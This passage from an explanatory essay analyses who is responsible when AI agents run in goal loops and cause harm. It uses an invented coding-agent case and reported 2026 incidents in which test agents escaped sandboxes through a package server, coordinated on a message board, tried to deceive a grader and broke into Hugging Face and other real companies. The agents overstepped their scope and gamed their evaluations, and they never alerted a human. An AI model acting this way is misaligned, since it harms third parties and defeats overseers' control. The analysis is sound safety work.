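# Who is responsible when an AI agent is kept working towards a goal until it does harm

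## How an agent loop works and what responsibility means

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps. Ordinary software gives the model a goal, carries out the action the model proposes, returns the result and prompts it for the next action, repeating this until some rule ends the run. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, often overnight and with nobody watching. When an agent damages something during such a run, several parties have usually contributed. Someone wrote the goal, someone else built the software that kept the agent going, and a company trained the model. Dividing responsibility among them requires knowing who set each condition of the run and who could have changed it.

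In an invented example, a developer at a concert ticket company has forty automated tests for the company's payment code, and several of them fail. On a Friday evening she tells a coding agent to keep trying until every test passes, turns off the requests for her to approve each action, and goes home. By nine o'clock, thirty-nine tests pass. The fortieth requests an order from a partner company's server, but the partner deleted that order a month ago, so no change to the ticket company's code can make the test pass. After about sixty attempts, the agent finds an administrator's password for the partner's server in an old file that a colleague left on the machine. Nobody gave the agent this password or permission to use it. The agent logs in and restores a copy of the order database made just before the deletion, which brings back the missing order and erases a month of newer ones. The fortieth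 test passes, and the run ends as a success.

### The parts of an agent

The *prompt* is the text the agent works from, here a single sentence. The *model* is the trained network, which can only read and produce text. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a guide from a student security club at Florida Atlantic University, explains that the model never runs anything. It produces a request, for example to read a certain file, and other software carries it out.

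That other software is the *harness*. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines it as the scaffolding around a model: the loop, the tools, the management of the model's input, and the guardrails. (Anthropic trains the Claude models and sells Claude Code, a coding agent built on them.) The United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) treats the harness as a layer to govern in its own right and distinguishes it from the environment, the world in which the agent does its task. In the invented case, the environment includes the old file and the partner's server.

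*Tools* are the actions the harness makes available. The developer's agent had a command line, which is a very broad tool because it can also be used to read old files and contact other computers. *Scope* is narrower and covers only the systems and actions that someone has authorised for the agent. The agent could reach the partner's server with its tools even though the server was outside its scope. Nobody had written the scope down, and nothing in the harness enforced it.

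The fortieth test made the job an *impossible task*, one that no agent could complete by the means its author intended. The agent got the job marked as done in a way the author did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*.

### The loop and its exits

Stripped of everything that makes it convenient, a loop with a goal looks like this:

```
for step in range(MAX_STEPS):                # step limit
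    if spent() >= BUDGET: break              # spending limit
    request = model(prompt, history, tools)
    if request == GIVE_UP: break             # exit option
    history.append(run(request))             # the harness acts
    if goal_met(history): break              # success check
```

A fifth way to end the run, human interruption, lies outside the code, because a person can halt the program at any line.

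| Exit | Who controls it | In the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step limit | The harness designer provides it; the operator or prompt author usually picks the number | None |
| Spending limit | As for the step limit | None |
| Exit option | The harness designer builds it or the prompt author writes it in; the model takes it | The prompt offered none |
| Success check | The prompt author writes the condition; the harness designer chooses what judges it | Asked only whether the tests passed |
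| Human interruption | The operator, if present | The developer was at home |

The simplest loops lack most of these lines. In the Florida Atlantic guide's version, the harness stops only when the model makes no more tool calls. Anthropic describes the same default in its documentation for programmers, where a loop without limits runs until Claude finishes on its own. With a goal feature, the model can no longer end the loop by itself. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) explains that in Claude Code, an evaluator model checks the goal condition each time Claude tries to stop and sends it back to work if the condition isn't met. Anyone who turns on such a feature overrides the model's own stopping point, and so has more reason to set another.

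Different products check for success in different ways. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the text of the goal is also the completion criterion, according to *Prompting*, a page of the Codex manual. The model doing the work marks the goal complete itself, but is instructed to compare the goal with test results, files and other evidence first. Claude Code uses a second, smaller model, which can return one of three verdicts according to Anthropic's documentation: not yet met, met, or impossible. This evaluator reads only the conversation and doesn't run commands or open files. In the invented case, either check would probably have reported success, because forty tests passed and the condition mentioned nothing else. An "impossible" verdict could have ended the run harmlessly, but only if, before finding the password, the agent had written in the conversation that the order no longer existed.

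Step limits can be hard or soft. Programmers who build on Claude can set a maximum number of turns, which the harness counts. In Anthropic's worked example, an agent repairs some failing tests in four turns, and a limit of two would have stopped it before it edited anything. Users of the goal command instead write a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" into the condition, and the evaluator judges from the conversation whether the agent has reached that limit. GitHub lists reaching a continuation limit, "if set", as one way an autonomous run of its Copilot agent can end. Even a hard limit prevents harm only if it stops the agent before the harmful step. If the ticket company's agent used the password on its sixty-first step, the limit would have had to be sixty or lower to save the partner's orders.

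A spending limit works in much the same way. It is meant to cap the operator's bill, so it protects outsiders only by accident. When a Codex goal reaches its budget, the agent should stop substantive work and summarise its progress and any obstacles.

The exit option matters most when a task is impossible. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* recommends that a goal define six things, two of which were missing from the developer's sentence. One is boundaries, meaning the files, tools and resources the agent may use. The other is a "blocked" condition, meaning the point at which the agent should stop and report that no defensible path remains. OpenAI leaves both for the user to write. The model can start a goal and mark it complete, but only the user or the system can pause or clear it. However, Codex suppresses the next automatic continuation if the agent goes a turn without using a tool, so an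 agent that reports a problem and then does nothing will stop.

Human interruption works only if somebody is there and presses the right key. Claude Code, for example, has a loop command that repeats a prompt at intervals. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a user attached to a background session presses Ctrl+C twice, they detach from the session and leave a waiting loop running, whereas pressing Escape stops the loop. In case a user forgets a loop, the harness designer has made recurring tasks expire after seven days.

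Approval requests are another control, but they block single actions and do not end the run. Claude Code's goal command leaves them in place. A user who wants the agent to work unattended turns on a separate automatic mode. When the goal command and automatic mode are both on, nobody has to approve the next action or the next turn. The developer in the invented example had both on.

### From Auto-GPT to the goal command

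*Demystifying loop engineering*, a post on the technology blog TechTalks, traces these loops to ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. Auto-GPT, a free program that Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, brought them to a wide public. It split a user's goal into smaller tasks and worked through them with OpenAI's models. In its "continuous mode", it ran without the user's authorisation. Its developers advise against this mode in the user guide, warning that it may cause the AI to run forever or to "carry out actions you would not usually authorize". Users can cap the number of runs or stop the program with Ctrl+C.

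Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, reduced the agent loop to one line of code in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, a post that DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles* dates to July 2025. The technique is named after a character in *The Simpsons*. Huntley describes its purest form as an endless loop that feeds the same file of instructions to a coding agent every time the agent finishes. The line contains no success check and no limit. Huntley says the technique works with any tool that does not cap usage, so the absence of a limit is part of the method.

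Huntley was using the technique to build a new programming language from scratch, and he watched the output for bad patterns. He writes that he would not use it on an existing code base. When the agent went wrong, he blamed himself and rewrote the instructions, because in his view it is easy to blame the tools instead of the operator. That is a reasonable rule for a man working alone in an empty repository, where a failed run leaves him with a broken program and some wasted money. It is less help in deciding who is responsible when the loss falls on someone else, as it did on the ticket company's partner. Huntley himself does not blame the operator for everything. He attributes the agent's habit of writing placeholder code to training, which rewarded the models for code that compiles, and no operator chose that reward.

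In 2026 the companies that train the models built the loop into their products. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 30 April 2026) describes the new Codex command as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop, which runs until Codex evaluates the goal as complete or the token budget runs out. Tokens are the units of text by which providers measure use. By the end of June Anthropic was publishing advice on the goal and loop commands in Claude Code. Its example goal is to reach a certain score on a web page's performance test, and it ends with "stop after 5 tries". The commercial versions have far more ways to stop than Huntley's line of code did. The model developer's engineers also now make many of the decisions about stopping that the hobbyist used to make.

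### The parties

When an agent does harm, there are four candidates for responsibility. The *prompt author* wrote the goal and instructions. The *harness designer* built or configured the loop, its tools, permissions, limits and ways of stopping. The *model developer* trained the model. The fourth is the model itself, whose output included the request to log in.

One person or company can hold several of these roles. The ticket company's developer wrote the prompt and also configured part of the harness when she switched off the approval requests. Huntley held every role in his experiment except model developer. When a user types Claude Code's loop command with nothing after it, the agent follows a maintenance prompt that Anthropic wrote, and Anthropic also built the harness and trained the model. OpenAI likewise writes some of the prompts for a Codex agent. Willison notes that the goal feature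 relies mainly on prompts that the software inserts automatically at the end of a turn.

The *operator* is whoever runs the agent on a given occasion. This is often one of the parties above, but it can be a fifth party, such as a colleague who starts the developer's script the following week without reading it. When a company tests a new model, an outside firm may build or host the test environment, and a mistake in its configuration can determine what the agent can reach.

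Industry writers often give a short answer about who is responsible. In *What is loop engineering?*, an explainer for IBM, Belcic and Stryker (2026) hold that human developers are ultimately responsible for all shipped code. This is a sound professional norm for software that a company releases, but the ticket company shipped nothing on Friday night. The harm came from an action the agent took while it was working, which no developer had a chance to review. Anthropic says that an agent's behaviour depends on its model, harness, tools and environment together, and that a poorly configured harness can undo good training. As a model developer, Anthropic has an obvious interest in directing attention to the other layers, but it also builds harnesses. The invented case supports its description, because a change at any of the four layers could have prevented the loss.

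### Three senses of "responsible"

*Causal responsibility* is a factual question of whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm. *Moral responsibility* is about blame, and it usually depends on what people knew or should have known and whether they could have acted differently. *Legal responsibility*, or liability, is about whom a court can punish or order to pay.

The three kinds of responsibility do not always go together. If the developer had known that the fortieth test could not pass, most people would blame her more, though her causal contribution would be the same. Her employer may have to compensate the partner even if no manager did anything wrong, because many legal systems make employers liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The model made a causal difference, since another model might have stopped and reported the missing order. Philosophers dispute whether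 it can deserve blame. Nobody can sue it, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing. Even if everyone agreed that the agent was at fault, the partner would bear the loss until the law assigned it to some person or company.

Lawyers in the United States and other common-law countries call a condition a *but-for cause* if the harm would not have happened without it. The invented case has many: the open-ended instruction, the missing limits, the disabled approvals, the forgotten password, the model's readiness to use it, and even the partner's deletion of its own record. Some of these are hard to establish. For example, to test whether the agent would have obeyed an instruction to stop when blocked, one could run the same task a hundred times with the instruction and a hundred times without it, then compare how often the agent stopped. Researchers have run experiments of this general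 kind.

Because the but-for test counts so many acts as causes, courts add a limit called *proximate cause*, which restricts liability to some of them, usually those from which this kind of harm was foreseeable. This limit excludes the partner's routine deletion. It probably does not exclude the decision to let an agent act without approval, since Auto-GPT's developers warned users about unauthorised actions. They also told users to proceed at their own risk. Those terms may affect a customer's claim against the toolmaker, but the partner in the invented case never agreed to them.

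An *intervening cause* is an act that occurs between a defendant's conduct and the harm and may relieve the defendant of liability. The agent logged in after all the human decisions had been made. If a human contractor had logged in instead, the developer would argue that the contractor's free choice broke the chain of causation between her instruction and the damage. The partner would reply that the choice was foreseeable and therefore did not break the chain. Whether a model's output can count as an intervening cause is a separate legal question.

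*Negligence* is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the damage. In a claim against the developer, the partner's lawyers would ask what a careful user writes before leaving an agent alone overnight, and they could cite published advice, such as OpenAI's, to set boundaries and a blocked condition. A harness designer could use the same kind of advice to show that it had instructed its users properly. But the advice could also be used to prove that the designer knew of the danger and still shipped a loop with no default limit, when a default like Claude Code's seven-day expiry would take little work to build. The claim against the model developer would be about whether reasonable care in training and testing would have produced a model less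 ready to use a password it came across. One defendant's carelessness does not excuse another's, and a court can hold several of them liable for the same loss. In most American states, the court can also reduce the partner's award if the partner was careless too, for instance in leaving an old administrator's password active.

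## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, hundreds of AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. They were trying to pass the test, and many had an impossible task. OpenAI had trained the models, configured the harness, set the budgets and started the runs, so most of the people who contributed to the harm worked there, though they did not all know the same things.

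### The benchmark

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) that measures how well agents can attack software. Wang, Schiller and colleagues made its 898 tasks from flaws in real programs (*ExploitGym*, 2026). An agent receives the program, an input that triggers the flaw, and access to a copy of the program on a separate machine. It has to use the flaw to read a secret string, the "flag", from that machine. An agent may get the flag through some other weakness, so an AI judge also reads the record of the run and decides whether the agent used the assigned flaw.

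Academics designed the benchmark and its methods. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were co-authors, and their companies commented on the design, provided access to models and helped to run some experiments. The paper, published in May 2026, warned that some of the flaws may not be exploitable, in which case "success is impossible", and that the researchers did not have a working solution for every task because such attacks are so hard to write. Each agent had two hours, and the best one solved 157 tasks. Across all the experiments, including some six-hour runs, the models solved 239 between them.

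Models reacted differently when a task looked hopeless. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after judging that the flaw would not get them in. In a few other runs, the agent reached the same conclusion and then searched for entirely new ways in. Wang and colleagues treated the discovery of alternative flaws as an important sign of capability, and it did no harm in the benchmark's closed containers.

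### From a blocked spreadsheet to Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Many sandboxes had no internet access, but agents in them could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted on its own servers. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many separate runs used the same login for it.

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI traces the break-in back to training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task whose materials were on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution for a long time, and tried and failed to get onto the internet by attacking Artifactory. On 12 May, another agent was missing a protein database file it needed for its task, so it left a note on Artifactory asking any agent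 that had the file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic took Artifactory offline late on 4 July.

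The outage led to a second investigation, and this time the responders found that the agents had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. On 5 July the responders took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then blocked the routes they knew about, reported the flaw to JFrog and rebuilt the service, which erased the message board as a side effect. OpenAI states that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of the board or see its significance at that point, although the on-call staff who responded on 27 June had already identified it.

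OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through another flaw in Artifactory and had started a new message board. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins exposed in a public dataset and posted them to the board. On 11 July, agents combined exposed logins with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems and began running commands on its production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold in one part of the system to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 production workers (the processes that handle datasets for the website), took passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

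Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company knew an autonomous agent system was responsible but not which model powered it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring alert showed that agents had got into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI thus took a week to learn what its agents had done, and it learned partly by exchanging information with Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July, describing the models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution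 for ExploitGym".

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outsiders examine the agents' records. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off.

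An attempt to cheat on the test led to the attack. Within hours of starting the main board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an AI judge to fail them for not using the assigned flaw. They therefore started large joint projects to deceive the grader, and went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grading worked. OpenAI had actually left the judge out of its version of the test, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the agents did this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

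Two of the seven questions the investigators answered bear directly on responsibility. One was what prompts the agents had received. The agents began with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, whose instructions made it clear that they should use only the specified flaw and told them that any other approach would fail. Once they reached the message board, they also received requests and assignments from other agents, and may have treated these as instructions. The investigators did not look into why, but an OpenAI researcher pointed out to them that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. On this evidence, the prompt author cannot be faulted for vagueness about the permitted method. The prompt was weaker on what an agent should do when that method could not work, a problem OpenAI describes under the heading "Difficult tasks without a safe exit".

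The other question, added at OpenAI's request, was whether the nature of the benchmark had contributed. The investigators concluded that it had. They cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the assigned flaw. An agent given an impossible task looks for ways to cheat. Because the tasks concern existing software, it often thinks of downloading another version or looking up instructions, which leads it to the package service, where the other agents' messages were. Wijk and colleagues add two conditions that came from OpenAI rather than the benchmark. The company launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and it gave some of them budgets large enough to run for many days.

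The investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and almost all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and could not query the main model. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although agents running on that model had joined the attack. They warn that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

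More important for dividing responsibility, the agreed scope left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, and how well the company had investigated. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. What the agents did and wrote that week is well documented by outsiders, but the evidence about training and about the decisions of late June and early July comes only from OpenAI. Much of that evidence is unflattering to the company, so it is easier to believe, but OpenAI's explanations of why things happened deserve more caution.

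### Why the agents kept going

No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. But these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. "Unsolved" does not quite mean "impossible". The benchmark's own estimate is that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible, or about 270 to 360, which is well over 198. That estimate may be too high, or OpenAI's models may have "solved" some impossible tasks through other flaws, since OpenAI's grader accepted any correct flag.

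Agents were also more likely to take part in the board if they had a larger reasoning budget, which is the amount of text a model may produce while working out what to do. OpenAI gave some agents far larger budgets than its products allow because it wanted to measure the most its models could achieve. It concludes that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment", because its agents rarely gave up and, as time went on, turned to more out-of-bounds methods.

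Part of this effect may be simple exposure. An agent that runs for three days has more opportunities to come across a message board than one that runs for an hour, and an agent that solves its task quickly has no reason to look for one. OpenAI's figures do not show how much of the effect comes from a growing willingness to break rules and how much from having more chances to. The distinction matters for training, but much less for whoever sets the budget, because a lower limit reduces both. The agent that started the main board posted its first request for help about seven hours after discovering that it could write to the shared storage, and by then it had decided that its task was impossible. Under the two-hour limit in the ExploitGym paper, it would have been stopped before posting that request. A smaller board already existed, so this alone might not have prevented the attack.

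Training had also rewarded the agents for leaving the bounds of their tasks. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found an agent whose task was to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a weakness in the test setup to get the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular update time, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time, and was rewarded for the same behaviour that OpenAI later saw in July. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

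OpenAI says that, in training on such a scale, infrastructure faults make it hard to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. This is a fair explanation of why broken tasks exist, but a weaker excuse for rewarding an agent that breaks into a machine to get round one. OpenAI had also trained the main model specifically to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while the first message board and the route to the internet were open. Past rewards gave a model trained under those conditions good reason to look for a message board when it was stuck.

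The strongest evidence on the harness comes from an experiment that OpenAI ran after the incident, using a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before its task) from OpenAI's commercial products, rather than the short, generic prompts that OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The product prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The result is preliminary, and OpenAI attributes it to ChatGPT's harness in one place and to Codex's in another. Since the experiment changed the harness and the prompt together, it can't show which of them caused the reduction. Even so, the effect is hard to dismiss because it is so large and came from software and text that OpenAI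 already had.

OpenAI ran the evaluation without its default filters because it was meant to measure maximum ability, and filters that block hacking would have made it useless. Wang and colleagues found that with the filters on, GPT-5.5 could not take a single action in 88.2% of cases and made no real progress in the rest. This is a reason to turn off filters on hacking, but not obviously a reason to omit an instruction to leave other people's systems alone, because the solutions that ExploitGym was designed to measure never require an agent to touch those systems.

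It also does not explain why OpenAI did not run its monitoring software on these evaluations. That software already read its models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write down as they work) during many training runs and most internal coding. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that version using what it had learned from the incident, so a monitor from early July might have done worse.

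### Who set which condition

OpenAI names no individuals and seldom identifies the team that made a decision. The staff groups below therefore follow the kind of work involved.

| Condition | Who set it | What they could have changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks that may have no solution | Benchmark authors | Marked the tasks without a known solution |
| The same tasks in OpenAI's test, with no safe exit | OpenAI's evaluation staff | Removed tasks that no model had solved, or accepted "impossible" as an answer |
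| Budgets of several days, a generic prompt, no monitoring of reasoning | OpenAI's evaluation staff | Lowered the limits and used the prompts and monitors the company already had |
| Rewards for out-of-bounds behaviour | OpenAI's training staff | Checked how agents had earned their rewards, and repaired or dropped broken tasks |
| Flaws in Artifactory | JFrog | Found and repaired them earlier |
| The run that continued after 27 June, and the restart on 7 July | OpenAI's incident responders and whoever approved the restart | Stopped the run; kept it stopped until they understood the agents' behaviour |
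| The decision to join the attack | The models | Declined, as a few agents did |

The benchmark's creators have the weakest connection to the harm. They could not simply delete the impossible tasks, because it is often difficult to prove that nobody can exploit a flaw. They disclosed the problem, kept their own runs short and packaged the tasks in closed environments. Two of them worked at OpenAI, so the company almost certainly knew about the warning. Their estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible suggests that they might have put the warning somewhere more prominent than a list of limitations. But they had no say in how many agents OpenAI launched or how long it ran them.

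Without flaws in JFrog's software, the agents would probably not have reached the internet in July. But the flaws were unknown until the agents found them, and OpenAI told JFrog about the first only on 6 July, two days before the agents got out again through another. The agents had needed no flaw for their message board in May. They wrote their notes with the shared login OpenAI had given them, and, as Wijk and colleagues point out, JFrog did not explicitly design Artifactory to keep its users from communicating. OpenAI had made a tool for distributing packages part of the barrier around its most dangerous tests, and by 5 July it knew that agents could get through. Hugging Face's own flaws and its users' exposed logins also made the break-in possible, as the forgotten password did in the ticket company's case, but neither Hugging Face nor its users had any influence over whether the agents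 tried to break in.

OpenAI's evaluation staff controlled more of the conditions than any other group. They chose the tasks, the budgets and the prompt, each of which made it more likely that an agent would run for days without a way to finish. Their best defence is that they were relying on other people's work, since an evaluator who believes the sandbox is sealed has less reason to worry about what happens inside it. This defence is reasonable for May, but it was much weaker after agents had taken over Artifactory during an earlier run of the same benchmark, if the evaluation staff knew about the takeover. OpenAI has not made clear whether they did.

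The incident responders had the most direct power to prevent the harm, since they could have stopped the agents. The on-call staff on 27 June had some excuse. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so an alert about suspicious network activity during a run may have looked like a normal part of the test. They may also not have heard what another team had seen in May. The responders had less excuse on 7 July, because by then they had found an administrator-level compromise and repaired the software that the agents had exploited. OpenAI then started new runs of the same benchmark, with agents that had the same habits and many of the same hopeless tasks. The responders had treated the episode as a fault in Artifactory, but it was also evidence of how the agents behaved, which patching Artifactory did not change. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say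 that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents.

OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on who can stop a run, who can approve a restart and which teams must respond. Responders to the most severe alerts should now pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules are sensible, but they also suggest that in June the person who received the alert had to justify stopping the run. It would have been safer to pause it unless others could justify continuing.

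Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that their own or other agents' behaviour was unintended. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. A few agents refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical". It also describes an agent that held back from unauthorised harm, then carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

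No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. Some of these agents wrote that it was not their task or that they had no user to tell, and none looked for a way to report. A reporting channel that the agents knew about would have given them someone to tell, but it might not have done much to change the minds of those that thought it was not their task.

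These records rule out the excuse that the agents misread the scope. They understood it well enough to describe it and usually exceeded it anyway. The prompt did not dictate the outcome either, since agents with similar tasks and the same board sometimes refused. What a model tends to do depends largely on its training, so a finding that the agents knew they were exceeding the scope also points to the people who rewarded them in training. Whether the model itself bears any blame is a philosophical question, and the answer would not change what OpenAI's staff could have done.

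### "A rare and unexpected confluence of events"

OpenAI's technical report describes the incident as a confluence of impossible tasks in ExploitGym, models that persisted over long periods, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goals. This is partly right, because no single condition seems to have been enough. Agents with solvable tasks seldom appeared on the board, and those with small budgets joined it less often. But OpenAI had a warning about each of the three conditions before it restarted the evaluations.

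The benchmark's paper had warned about impossible tasks in May, and OpenAI's records already showed which tasks its models had never solved. OpenAI had also trained the main model to be persistent. Agents had been posting messages to each other on Artifactory since 12 May. One team had noticed the messages in late May, and the on-call staff had identified the message board on 27 June.

In May, agents had gone through much the same sequence, starting with a task that had no solution and ending up in somebody else's Hugging Face account. Agents with blocked tasks had attacked Artifactory, left notes for one another and reached the internet. Some had used exposed Hugging Face logins to look for a missing file. On 26 May, agents used six such logins to create a repository on Hugging Face's site and set up a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected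 with the July break-in, and its staff may have learned of it only from the later investigation.

Such behaviour does not seem to require a hacking test either. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior* describes experiments in which the security company gave agents routine office jobs, such as researching documents and maintaining backups, on a fictional firm's network. In some situations the agents began offensive hacking without being told to. Because this was a simulation, it is little guide to how often such things happen in practice, but it is some evidence that they can happen without an unusual combination of circumstances.

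The word "rare" can also mislead when a system is this large. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were, say, 30,000, the 1,200 on the message board would have been 4% of them. A developer who tried a single agent would most likely have seen nothing wrong, but an operator who starts 30,000 should expect to see behavior that occurs in only one agent in a thousand. In this case, the agents that found a way out also left directions for the others.

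OpenAI's description is most accurate about the scale of the attack. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators, who studies such risks for a living, calls the incident "absolutely wild". Hundreds of agents divided up the work, recruited one another and gave up their own chances of passing to help the rest. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of agents acting offensively without authorisation. Its staff could not reasonably have predicted all of that on 7 July, but they could have predicted two things that would have been reason enough to wait: that agents on this benchmark would again try to get out through Artifactory, and that an agent that reached the internet might use other people's logins.

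By the day of the restart, OpenAI as a company had most of the relevant facts, though perhaps no one person did. The team that had seen the message board in May, the on-call staff of 27 June and the leaders of the July response each knew part of the story. That may well make each of them less morally to blame. It seems a weaker excuse for OpenAI, which decided how its teams shared information, whatever a civil court or a prosecutor might decide. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

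## Anthropic's test incidents and the agent that could not quit

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026 prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity testing the same day, and by 24 July its staff had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. In August, while collecting records for an outside review, they found a fourth, from January. The agent in that run had tried eight times to abandon its task, but the command for doing so did not work. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

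### The common set-up

The security company Irregular built all four exercises. It was also behind the simulated office network in which agents began hacking unprompted. Each exercise set a fictional scenario in which the agent had to get a flag from another machine, as in ExploitGym. Anthropic wrote the prompts and ran the models. Like OpenAI, it switched off its usual filters against cyberattacks for the tests.

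Every prompt incorrectly stated that the agent had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular had left a connection open, and that neither company knew until the July review. The prompts also did not list the systems the agent could attack or limit where it could look for the flag. Anthropic's fuller study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which followed on 9 September, reports that each run involved one agent working alone for roughly 10 to 34 hours. There were seven runs because one exercise went wrong four times.

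| Model | The trouble with the task | What the agent did | What ended the run or the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 | The agent made its own target unreachable | Entered a third party's system and read one person's private information | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent could not get the flag from the fictional company, which shared a name with a real one | Attacked the real company and took user data; in one run, it also deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
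| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name, then used a security firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The environment switched off the target after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

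In three of these cases, the agent had run out of legitimate options, or had at least made little progress for a long time, before it targeted outsiders. Opus 4.7 first took about 1,800 actions against its intended target. The internal research model lost its target because the environment's time limit applied to the target machine but not to the agent, so the agent kept running after the exercise was effectively over.

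Mythos 5's case is different because a long struggle with a hopeless task cannot explain what it did. It reached the real internet by its thirtieth action and had settled on the malicious package before its seventieth. The exercise may even have prompted the plan. The fictional company's files included instructions for staff to install the missing package, and Anthropic finds it plausible, but is not sure, that Irregular intended players to supply it. In a properly sealed exercise, the same plan might have been a clever solution. The agent went on to look for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. The registry removed the package within the hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it.

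The false statement about internet access was probably worse than saying nothing. An agent that believes it has no connection has a reason to assume a real website is simulated. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Such an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, which would make a claim of no access false.

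### Eight attempts to stop

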